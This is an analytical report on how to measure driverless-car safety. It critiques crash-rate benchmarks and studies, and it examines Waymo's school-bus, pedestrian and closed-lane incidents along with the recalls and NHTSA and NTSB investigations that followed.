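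Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash reports and state mileage data for the counties where the company operates. They included only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They assumed that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police, and raised the human injury rate to account for this. They also gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They could not adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

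Waymo did this analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but it published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the list of crashes. The results have also been stable. At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 82 per cent fewer with any injury. Insurance claims show a similar difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

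### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, made its own comparison in the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers began with the crash reports that companies must file with the federal regulator NHTSA under its Standing General Order. Many of these describe contact so slight that no ordinary driver would have called the police, so the researchers read the written accounts of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 per cent.

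Of these, 64 involved Waymo vehicles without a driver, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower (ratio 0.32, 95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40). Waymo's vehicles ran into the back of another car 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but this figure is based on only two crashes.

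The size of the advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains part of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from location, since Waymo's benchmark is weighted towards the busy streets where it operates and the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco is large by either method, at 90 per cent by its own count and 76 per cent by the IIHS rates.

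Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, whereas a human-driven car always contains at least one person who can be hurt. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public if the empty trips replace other traffic, but it doesn't mean that the software avoids collisions better.

The IIHS study also shows how little we can learn from these records about driving in particular conditions. It found that 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. This could mean that Waymo drives badly at night or that it drives a lot at night. If a fifth of its miles were in the dark, its night-time crash rate would be nearly three times its daytime rate. If three-fifths were, the night-time rate would be less than half the daytime rate. Teoh and colleagues had no data on mileage by lighting, so they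 rightly don't choose between these explanations.

### How an average hides a rare failure

Suppose 0.1 per cent of a fleet's miles are abnormal, and the crash rate in those miles is 20 times the usual rate. If the usual rate is 1 crash per million miles, the overall rate is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 20 = 1.019 crashes per million miles,

which is only 1.9 per cent higher. Over 100 million miles, the company would expect about 102 crashes instead of 100. Chance alone often moves such a count by 10, so nobody would notice the difference.

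If human drivers crash 4 times per million ordinary miles and 8 times per million abnormal ones, the fleet crashes about 75 per cent less often per mile than they do overall, but two and a half times as often in abnormal conditions.

The failure would be much easier to find if the company had labelled the abnormal miles. Those 100,000 miles would include about two crashes, compared with 0.1 expected at the usual rate. At that rate, only about one in 200 samples of this size would have two or more crashes.

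Two crashes out of 102 is a small share, and a company trying to reduce total crash harm should work on the other 100. But the risk falls unevenly, because a road worker or a traffic officer spends whole shifts in conditions that the average passenger meets for a few seconds a month. The crash total also leaves out harm without a collision, such as when a vehicle blocks a fire engine.

### Dawn, dusk and turns

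One widely reported study found conditions in which automated vehicles seemed to do worse than people. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared 548 crashes of automated vehicles in California with crashes of human-driven ones. They matched each automated crash with five human crashes on the same type of road, at the same or a similar location, and controlled for day of the week and time of day. They then used a statistical model to estimate which features were more common in the automated crashes.

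Most features, including rain, were less common. But the odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95 per cent interval 2.55 to 10.79) and 1.99 for turning (1.42 to 2.78). Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest, but didn't test, that changing light and long shadows may confuse the sensors and that turns demand more awareness of other traffic.

The study behind the first result compared crashes with other crashes and had no mileage for either group at dusk, so it could not measure accident rates at that time. Gizmodo nevertheless reported an accident rate 5.25 times higher at dawn and dusk, and the paper's abstract suggests the same. If, over the same distance, people had 100 crashes by day and 5 at dusk, and automated vehicles had 20 by day and 3 at dusk, the odds ratio for dusk would be (3/20) / (5/100) = 3. Automated vehicles would still have crashed 40 per cent less often than people at dusk. The ratio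 would be high because they crashed 80 per cent less often by day.

The dusk result has other weaknesses. In the full data, which also include cars with driver assistance, 3.5 per cent of the automated or assisted crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9 per cent of the human ones, which is the opposite of the matched result. If the share was similar among the 548 matched crashes, the estimate rests on about 19 of them. The researchers had already controlled for the time of day, so much of the remaining difference in light may come from the season or from how somebody filled in the form.

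Some of the "automated" crashes happened while a person was driving. Automated vehicles were in manual mode in 72 per cent of the crashes where they hit a human-driven vehicle from behind. If these crashes stayed in the matched set, the comparison is partly between two groups of human drivers.

Other critics complained that the sample was small and that companies don't always report their own accidents accurately, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars Safer Than Humans Except in Turns, Study Finds*. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid praised the data but said that the statistical approach obscures the specific technical problems behind the crashes.

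*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a later preprint, casts doubt on the result for turns. Jang compared the mix of crash types in 828 crashes involving automated vehicles with that in a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of the driverless crashes, between 0.23 and 0.46 times the human share. A language model had sorted the crashes by type from the companies' written accounts, and Jang couldn't directly check its accuracy for this type. Missed crashes alone could explain the difference only if the model had missed more than half of the crashes of this type. However, a cruder check without the language model did not confirm the result once Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the places where the fleets drive.

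Jang warns that the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Abdel-Aty and Ding estimated the relative odds of a crash within matched scenarios, while Jang compared the mix of crash types once a crash had happened. Neither study measures crashes per mile, but the available rates are lower for automated vehicles. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by its benchmark, and Teoh and colleagues found 61 per cent fewer side-on and angled crashes. The effect of dawn and dusk is still unclear, because Teoh and colleagues counted them as daylight.

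In Abdel-Aty and Ding's data, about 5 per cent of the crashes involving automated or assisted driving happened at roadworks or near an earlier incident, compared with 1.3 per cent of those involving human drivers alone. But driver assistance seems to account for most of the difference. Its share was about 7.5 percentage points higher than that of the automated systems, which implies roughly 1.4 per cent for the automated systems, almost the same as for human drivers.

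### Zoox, Cruise and the Chinese operators

Nearly all the rates describe Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage. In the IIHS sample, Amazon's Zoox had 53 crashes, ten of them serious enough that a person might have called the police. Without Zoox's mileage, nobody can tell whether that is many or few. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless service in October 2023, had 41 crashes of that severity in driverless operation. Side-on collisions made up 29 per cent of these, compared with 17 per cent for Waymo. The difference could reflect worse driving at junctions, or just more driving in San Francisco.

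Studies meant to include every company can end up describing only one if they select crashes by operator type. Waymo reports a driverless car as having no operator, whereas Cruise reported a remote operator. Jang found that 455 of the 456 crashes reported with no operator in the period studied were Waymo's.

Public data on Chinese fleets are even scarcer. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) examines records of emergency braking by driverless taxis in China for conditions that tended to occur with it. Such records are useful because hard braking can reveal a close call that never became a crash. But a vehicle may brake hard because of someone else's mistake, and one that fails to notice a hazard won't brake for it. The study gives no crash rate to compare with Waymo's.

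### Violations that cause no crash

If a driverless taxi drives past an officer signaling it to stop and no crash follows, there may be no public record, because none of the available sources was designed to record such events.

| Source | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | Crashes above a damage or injury threshold | Any violation without a crash |
| California disengagement reports | Moments when a test driver took over or the system gave up control | Violations that the driver let pass, and cars with no driver |
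| Police citations | Violations that an officer saw and could assign to someone | Everything that happened out of sight |
| Complaints | Events that somebody noticed and bothered to report | Violations that the people on board didn't recognise |

Until June 2025, the federal order on crash reporting covered almost any physical contact. The current version sets a minimum for property damage, close to the thresholds for police reports. This makes comparisons with human drivers easier but leaves out many small scrapes that might have pointed to a problem. The companies also write the accounts themselves, and Jang found that in at least 18 per cent of crashes in which an airbag had deployed, the account did not mention it. California has collected reports of crashes with any amount of damage since 2014, but these also leave out events that did not end in a crash. *Examining accident reports involving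 autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) describes the common types of collision in the early California reports.

Disengagement reports come closer to recording failures of judgement, but they depend on the test driver. A cautious driver who takes over at every set of cones produces more disengagements than a relaxed one using the same software. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite an early analysis, Dixit, Chand and Nair's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), which attributed 56 per cent of disengagements to system failures, 27 per cent to the driver's own decision and 10 per cent to the road infrastructure. These categories don't show whether the car was about to break a rule.

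Citations depend on where the police are, although cameras on school buses can catch violations that no officer sees. Sometimes a single witness with a phone reveals a violation that official systems miss. NHTSA opened the investigation described in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) based on one media report. The agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

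A fleet's crash record can also improve while its violation record worsens. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, California banned Waymo's taxis from freeways in 2026 after incidents at roadworks and with a police vehicle. Waymo said the encounters at roadworks had caused no injuries or collisions. The newspaper's analysis found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling at the time.

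### The inquiry into Tesla's supervised software

The largest known collection of violation reports concerns cars that have a driver. In October 2025, the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) over violations such as driving through red lights. The agency's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes the inquiry, which covers an estimated 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA acted on complaints from the public, crash reports and media reports, and its opening file lists 44 complaints.

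The early count was 58 incidents. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for data to assess how well the software detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). By then the agency had identified at least 80 violations, according to 32cars.ru's car-news report *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*. Of these, 62 came from owners' complaints, 14 from Tesla and four from the media.

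According to Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, the inquiry was still open in March 2026. It remained separate from NHTSA's investigation into the same software's crashes in poor visibility, which the agency had just moved to a more advanced stage. That investigation covers nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian.

The 80 violations reported among 2.9 million cars are good evidence that the problem recurs, but they are almost no help in estimating how often. Nobody knows what proportion of violations is reported. If it is one in a thousand, 80 reports represent 80,000 violations. The proportion probably varies with the kind of violation, since an owner is more likely to complain about a car running a red light than about one choosing a lane badly. Publicity about the inquiry may also have prompted more complaints.

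These reports also can't be compared directly with the record of a driverless fleet. An attentive driver will prevent some violations and most of the resulting crashes, so a low crash rate for supervised cars reflects both the software and the driver. The driver can also report what the car did, whereas a driverless taxi has no one at the wheel to do so. Tesla has nevertheless used its statistics to argue that the software is far safer than human driving. A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), drawing on a Reuters investigation, calls those statistics misleading and incomplete and says they expose gaps in NHTSA's own data.

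### Counting encounters instead of miles

The useful measure of how a fleet handles an abnormal condition is the number of failures divided by the number of encounters. If a fleet encounters 1,000 officers directing traffic and disobeys 50 of them, its failure rate is 5 per cent, however many miles it drives.

Counting the encounters is the hard part. A company could search its logs for encounters in which the software recognised an officer, but this would leave out the worst failures, in which it never recognised the officer at all. Suppose the vehicles met 1,000 officers, and the software recognised 950 and disobeyed 10 of them. It missed the other 50 and drove past 40 of those. The company would count 10 failures in 950 encounters, or about 1 per cent, when the true rate was 5 per cent. The count therefore has to come from something other than the software under test. Reviewers could use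 police deployment records, roadworks permits and the times of power cuts to choose which vehicle recordings to check. They could also check a random sample of the other recordings to estimate how many encounters the official records had missed.

Researchers also have to define failure before looking at the results. Disobeying the officer counts, but so should stopping in the middle of the junction and blocking traffic. Each record would need the software version, the light and weather, and whether remote staff helped, because a success with human help is weaker evidence about the software. Teoh and colleagues ask for part of this. They want companies to report mileage by month, location and mode of operation, and they want federal crash reports to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance. Researchers could then calculate rates for companies other than Waymo, but not rates per encounter.

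A comparison with people would need the same count for human drivers, but most of their driving is not recorded. Fixed cameras at roadworks or at junctions under police control could record human drivers and self-driving vehicles at the same place and under the same instructions. This seems feasible for common situations, since about 300 encounters without a failure are enough to show that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Companies would have to pool their records, including those of their own vehicles' failures, to study situations that a whole fleet meets only a few times a year.

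## Incidents at stopped school buses and schools

School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film vehicles passing illegally, so the school district can count a driverless fleet's failures without relying on the fleet's own software. When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, its driver turns on flashing red lights and extends a stop sign from the left side. Every state requires other drivers to stop for these signals, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Traffic must then wait for perhaps a minute in lanes that are otherwise open, often in both directions.

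In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too soon.

### Why the cars drove on

Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025, this feature had been in the software for some time without causing cars to pass stopped school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of its way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

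Waymo hasn't published the calculation, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a car moves whenever it estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that it is blocking a priority vehicle. If a new prediction method raises that estimate from 10 to 60 per cent for a bus unloading children, the car drives off instead of waiting, even though the yielding feature hasn't changed. The new method might still be more accurate on average if it better predicts when ordinary buses will pull out, so engineers who tested only the predictions could miss the problem. To catch it, they would have to test the whole system beside a stopped school bus until the bus left.

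The car's software wrongly predicted that staying stopped for the school bus would impede it. A bus that is unloading children isn't about to move, so a car waiting for it isn't in its way. Because of this error, the software treated the duty to stay stopped as conflicting with the duty not to impede the bus, and it wrongly put the second duty first.

### A change of priority

Engineers could have corrected the prediction, the ranking of the two duties, or both. Waymo says it changed the ranking, so the updated software no longer puts moving out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. In the invented example, a prediction of 60 per cent would now do no harm. Changing the ranking seems the better fix, because a later release could introduce prediction errors again.

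Waymo doesn't specify whether the new priority is absolute or just carries more weight, in which case a long enough obstruction could still override it. Its filing also mentions no exception for an ambulance stuck behind the waiting car. Whether absolute or weighted, the priority protects children only if the software recognises the bus's signals.

Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued past the stop arm. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the behaviour. The company installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule.

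On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a fix and would file a recall for it (Topka's email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025)). Waymo's safety board decided to file one on 2 December. Every car already had the update by then, so the recall put the defect on the public record without changing how the cars drove.

### Which incidents the recall explains

Waymo links 12 citations to the behaviour, all from 25 September to 14 November 2025. The school districts counted every illegal pass they knew of, whatever the cause. Austin's figures come from Austin ISD's letter *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), CBS News, and Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). Atlanta's earlier figure comes from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school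 buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and the later one comes from Blad.

| Who counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo (citations linked to the yielding behaviour) | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| Austin schools (all illegal passes) | August to 20 November 2025 | 19 |
| Austin schools | August to 1 December 2025 | 20 |
| Austin schools | August 2025 to late January 2026 | 23 |
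| Atlanta schools (all illegal passes) | May to early December 2025 | 6 |
| Atlanta schools | May 2025 to late January 2026 | 9 |

At least seven of Austin's first 19 incidents are therefore not among the citations that Waymo attributes to the yielding feature. Austin's videos go back to the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* (2025). Most of the fleet didn't have the new release then. Atlanta's count begins in May, three months before the release. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with that release, so any earlier incident must have had another cause.

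Austin ISD put the rate at 1.5 violations a week. In the most alarming case, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district also complained that five violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, and concluded that the updates weren't working as intended. But the latest violation recorded by then was on 14 November, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and Waymo was still installing the update until the 17th, so the cars involved may not have had it yet.

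The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused. Such a limit on the operational design domain would have cost the company business at busy times of day, but it would have prevented most encounters with school buses even if Waymo had misidentified the cause of the violations.

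### A hidden stop arm and a wrong answer

The incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation, in Atlanta on 22 September, may have had a different cause from the one given in the recall. A Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA, the car first stopped, then steered right to clear the bus's front corner, turned left across its front, and drove down the road past its whole left side. The car passed close to children who were getting off.

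Waymo said the car couldn't detect the flashing lights or the stop sign from its angle of approach, and that it drove slowly and kept a safe distance from the children, according to The Washington Times (2025). Waymo also said the bus was partly blocking the driveway the car was leaving (TechInformed's *US opens probe after Waymo driverless car passes stopped school bus*). If Waymo's account is right, the car was missing information that a better ranking of duties wouldn't have provided.

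But this explains only the start of the manoeuvre. The car also passed an extended crossing arm, a bar at the front of the bus that keeps children from walking too close to it, and then the stop arm itself. A careful driver would have guessed from the stationary school bus and the children that the signals were on. (Waymo's first known case of the recalled behaviour has the same date, but the company describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, and doesn't link it to Atlanta.)

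Waymo's vehicles may have had a wider problem recognising the signals. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo met the Austin district in December to discuss collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo would have had little need for such data if it had blamed only the yielding feature.

Another cause was clear in a later incident in Austin. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes it. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't enforce them. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, on a road with two through lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming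 the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth human driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms. The car behind it followed, so six vehicles passed the bus in all. Nobody was hurt.

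The remote agent's answer clearly played a part, because the car stayed stopped until it received the answer. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, and its preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent answered no. The agent may have misread a clear picture or had a poor one.

Whatever the reason, a single mistaken "no" was enough to send the car past the bus. A safer design would treat "no" as one piece of evidence and keep the car stopped while its own cameras still detected a stop arm. A needless wait would usually delay the car by a minute. Five weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo what role remote assistance played at stopped school buses, and what criteria the software or the staff used to decide that a car could proceed.

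### The incidents after the update

The violations continued after every car had the new software. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed an Austin bus whose signals had been on for nearly a minute, according to a district official (Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, 2025). By late January, as CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*, Austin had recorded at least four violations by Waymo's cars since the update. The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation (Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, 2026).

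The update probably still helped. Excluding about three weeks of holidays, the period from 17 November to 23 January had six to seven weeks of school. The district recorded four violations in that time, but would have recorded about ten at the earlier rate of 1.5 a week. This fits the view that the yielding feature caused many of the incidents and something else caused the rest.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy for a recall was adequate. The agency says that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, and it wants to find out what caused them. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

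The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose the fleet had 12 incidents a month for the two months before the update was complete, and 3 a month for the nine months of school that followed. That would be 24 before and 27 after, even though the rate had fallen by three-quarters. To calculate the real change, outsiders would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered, as well as the incident totals. NHTSA treats those totals as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a website about AI failures.

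Waymo's reply also has gaps, because unrecorded violations don't lead to citations and the months since March include the summer holidays. But if Austin's cameras were working as before, a spring and early autumn without a citation would be a real improvement on 1.5 violations a week.

Waymo also claims that its cars do better than people around school buses, but the figures it cites don't settle this. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the cars handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week across the country, and that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would have had about 54 in a school year of 36 weeks, or roughly 0.5 per cent of the combined total. They did better than people only if they made up more than roughly 0.5 per cent of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus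 in Austin. Neither Waymo nor the district has published that share.

### What Waymo's explanation can establish

Waymo's explanation makes it credible that the yielding feature caused some of the incidents. The company can examine evidence that outsiders can't, including what each car predicted and planned from moment to moment. It identified a specific release, feature and mechanism, so its explanation could be proved wrong. NHTSA can also demand the underlying records, which gives Waymo a reason to be accurate.

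NHTSA asked for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. If the yielding feature was responsible, these records should show a prediction, just before the car drove off, that it was blocking a priority vehicle. Engineers could also replay the same encounter with three versions of the software. The version from before August and the updated version should stay stopped, while the August release should drive on. If the updated version also drives on, the incident had some other cause.

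Waymo's account can't establish that the yielding feature was the only cause, or that the update solved the whole problem. Waymo decided which citations to link to the feature, and a company benefits from presenting a problem as a single fault that it has already corrected. If it links only the incidents that fit, the repair will look complete even if cars continue to pass buses for other reasons. The district's cameras provide a useful check because they record every pass, whatever the cause.

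### The child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, according to another preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the street through the gap in front of it. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked, but its front right corner struck her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

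Waymo said that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad quotes the statement). An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the car's fast reaction made the collision much less severe.

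In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car showed "appropriate caution" before the child appeared, given that it was close to a school at drop-off time with children nearby. There were also a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. "Appropriate caution" is a vague legal standard that is hard to turn into a number. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, so the car's 17 mph was well within it. But a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The car could have sped up from 15 to 17 mph in about 4 metres, so these figures don't show that it broke the lower limit.

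Waymo's figures give a rough idea of how much the approach speed mattered. When a car brakes at a constant rate a over a distance s,

impact speed² = starting speed² − 2as.

Braking from about 17 mph to 6 mph reduced the square of the car's speed by 17² − 6² = 253. A car that braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had started at less than √253, or about 15.9 mph. This is a rough estimate because the speeds are approximate and she was moving, but it suggests that a car still travelling at the previous zone's 15 mph limit might not have hit her.

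The same calculation applies to Waymo's hypothetical human driver, whose braking reduced the square of the speed by only 17² − 14² = 93, presumably because people react more slowly. Starting at 10 mph, that driver would have hit her at no more than about 3 mph. Waymo's comparison appears to give the human the same starting speed as the car, so it supports the claim that the car reacted faster than a person would have, but doesn't show that a cautious person would have been driving at 17 mph past a line of cars dropping off children.

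## Incidents at closed lanes and under police direction

Temporary road closures vary far more in appearance than stopped school buses, which look much the same across the United States. A contractor can close a ramp with a sign or a lane with a row of cones, and a police officer can stop all traffic in one direction with one patrol car. Waymo filed three recalls in 2026 because its cars handled such instructions badly, and California barred the cars from its freeways.

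### Ramp signs in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area

On 11 April 2026, about five months after Waymo began using freeways, one of its cars drove past a ramp-closure sign in Phoenix and into a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo described these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it amended on 2 July. Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had better ways to learn about and respond to closures.

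On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

These closures posed different problems for the planner. The Phoenix closures were scheduled, so a dispatcher with an up-to-date list could have rerouted the cars. In the Bay Area, the freeway was open but some of its lanes were closed, so a car on a suitable route might still have to work out from the cones which lanes it could use.

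One passenger, Elliot Slade, described such a ride in May to CBS San Francisco, as reported in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He said the lanes were merging and other cars were "all over the place". He could see construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. Police chased it, and it eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. Slade thought he was about to die, which may have affected his recollection, but the merging traffic he mentions fits one of the causes Waymo later gave.

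Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so seven entries in one day may be one failure repeated seven times. The repetition also means a warning from the first car could have protected the others if someone had noticed its mistake quickly enough.

### Failing to recognise the zone, and ranking it too low

Waymo says in the filing that the incidents occurred because the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

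Waymo says the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. If the map also showed the ramp as open, the planner had no information that it was closed, and even well-ranked rules would not have kept the cars off it.

The mistake about priorities can happen even when the car has recognised the cones. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h beside a closed lane when another vehicle starts to merge towards it. The planner estimates a 1 per cent chance of a collision if the car brakes in its lane, and 0.1 per cent if it moves between two cones into the closed lane, which looks empty. A planner that puts minimising estimated risk first will choose the closed lane.

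The lane looks safe only because the closure has kept other traffic out of it. Workers or parked machinery may be half a kilometre further on. At 100 km/h, a planner with a five-second horizon covers about 140 metres, so its estimate includes the merging car but not the workers. A rule against entering closed lanes is valuable largely because it protects people the car can't yet detect. A planner that trades off the rule against the hazards it can detect loses that protection.

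An absolute ban on entering closed lanes would also be a mistake. If a lorry is about to crush the car against a barrier, and the first 100 metres of the closed lane are clear, the car should go between the cones. It should then slow down and stop, or leave the lane as soon as it safely can. Waymo said that its cars may "enter and drive at speed" in construction zones, so the defect it described also covers what the cars do after entering.

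Waymo doesn't say which of the seven Bay Area cars missed the cones and which recognised the zone but ranked it too low. These failures need separate fixes, better recognition for the first and a better ranking for the second. Waymo had also changed the ranking of two duties in the school-bus recall six months earlier, and violations continued.

### What Waymo changed in June

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, all capable of driverless freeway travel. Waymo started installing the new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway service on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June.

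The software addressed both causes. It was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better and to rank them more appropriately against other hazards. A car would also slow down if it detected that it might be in a construction zone, which is sensible because it doesn't require certainty. With braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 96 metres to stop from 100 km/h but only 24 metres from 50 km/h, so slowing down early gives it much more room to stop if a worker appears.

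Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistance do more once a car was inside a zone. The software also improved the response to authorised emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, this improvement applies "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone".

Because of that condition, a repaired car that missed every sign of roadworks would not slow down or, going by the filing's wording, respond better to a patrol car. The same would be true if police had stopped traffic for a reason other than roadworks.

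### Eleven more incidents

The problem came back in the autumn. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 19 November it filed a new recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole driverless fleet.

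| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Freeway limits, then operational measures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones in the Bay Area | Freeway limits, then new software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones | No freeway trips; recall on 19 November |

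On 9 November, three Waymo cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction. These entries are the most awkward for Waymo because they followed an update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

A spokesman for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. If this date and Waymo's are both right, these were different events, and at least six cars entered closed lanes within five days. If the DMV and Waymo were describing the same three cars, one of them has the date wrong. An entry on 5 November would not be evidence that an update installed the next day had failed.

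Waymo had no software remedy when it filed the closed-lane recall, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on one. In the meantime, it has stopped freeway trips nationwide. This limit on the operational design domain should prevent problems with closed freeway lanes without a software fix, but the cars still encounter cones and police officers on city streets.

Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but 11 incidents are too few to show that entering a closed lane is fairly safe. Even if each were an independent trial, up to 24 per cent of such entries could end in a collision, at 95 per cent confidence. Cars that enter the same closure on the same day provide less evidence than independent trials would.

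### The traffic break on Interstate 280

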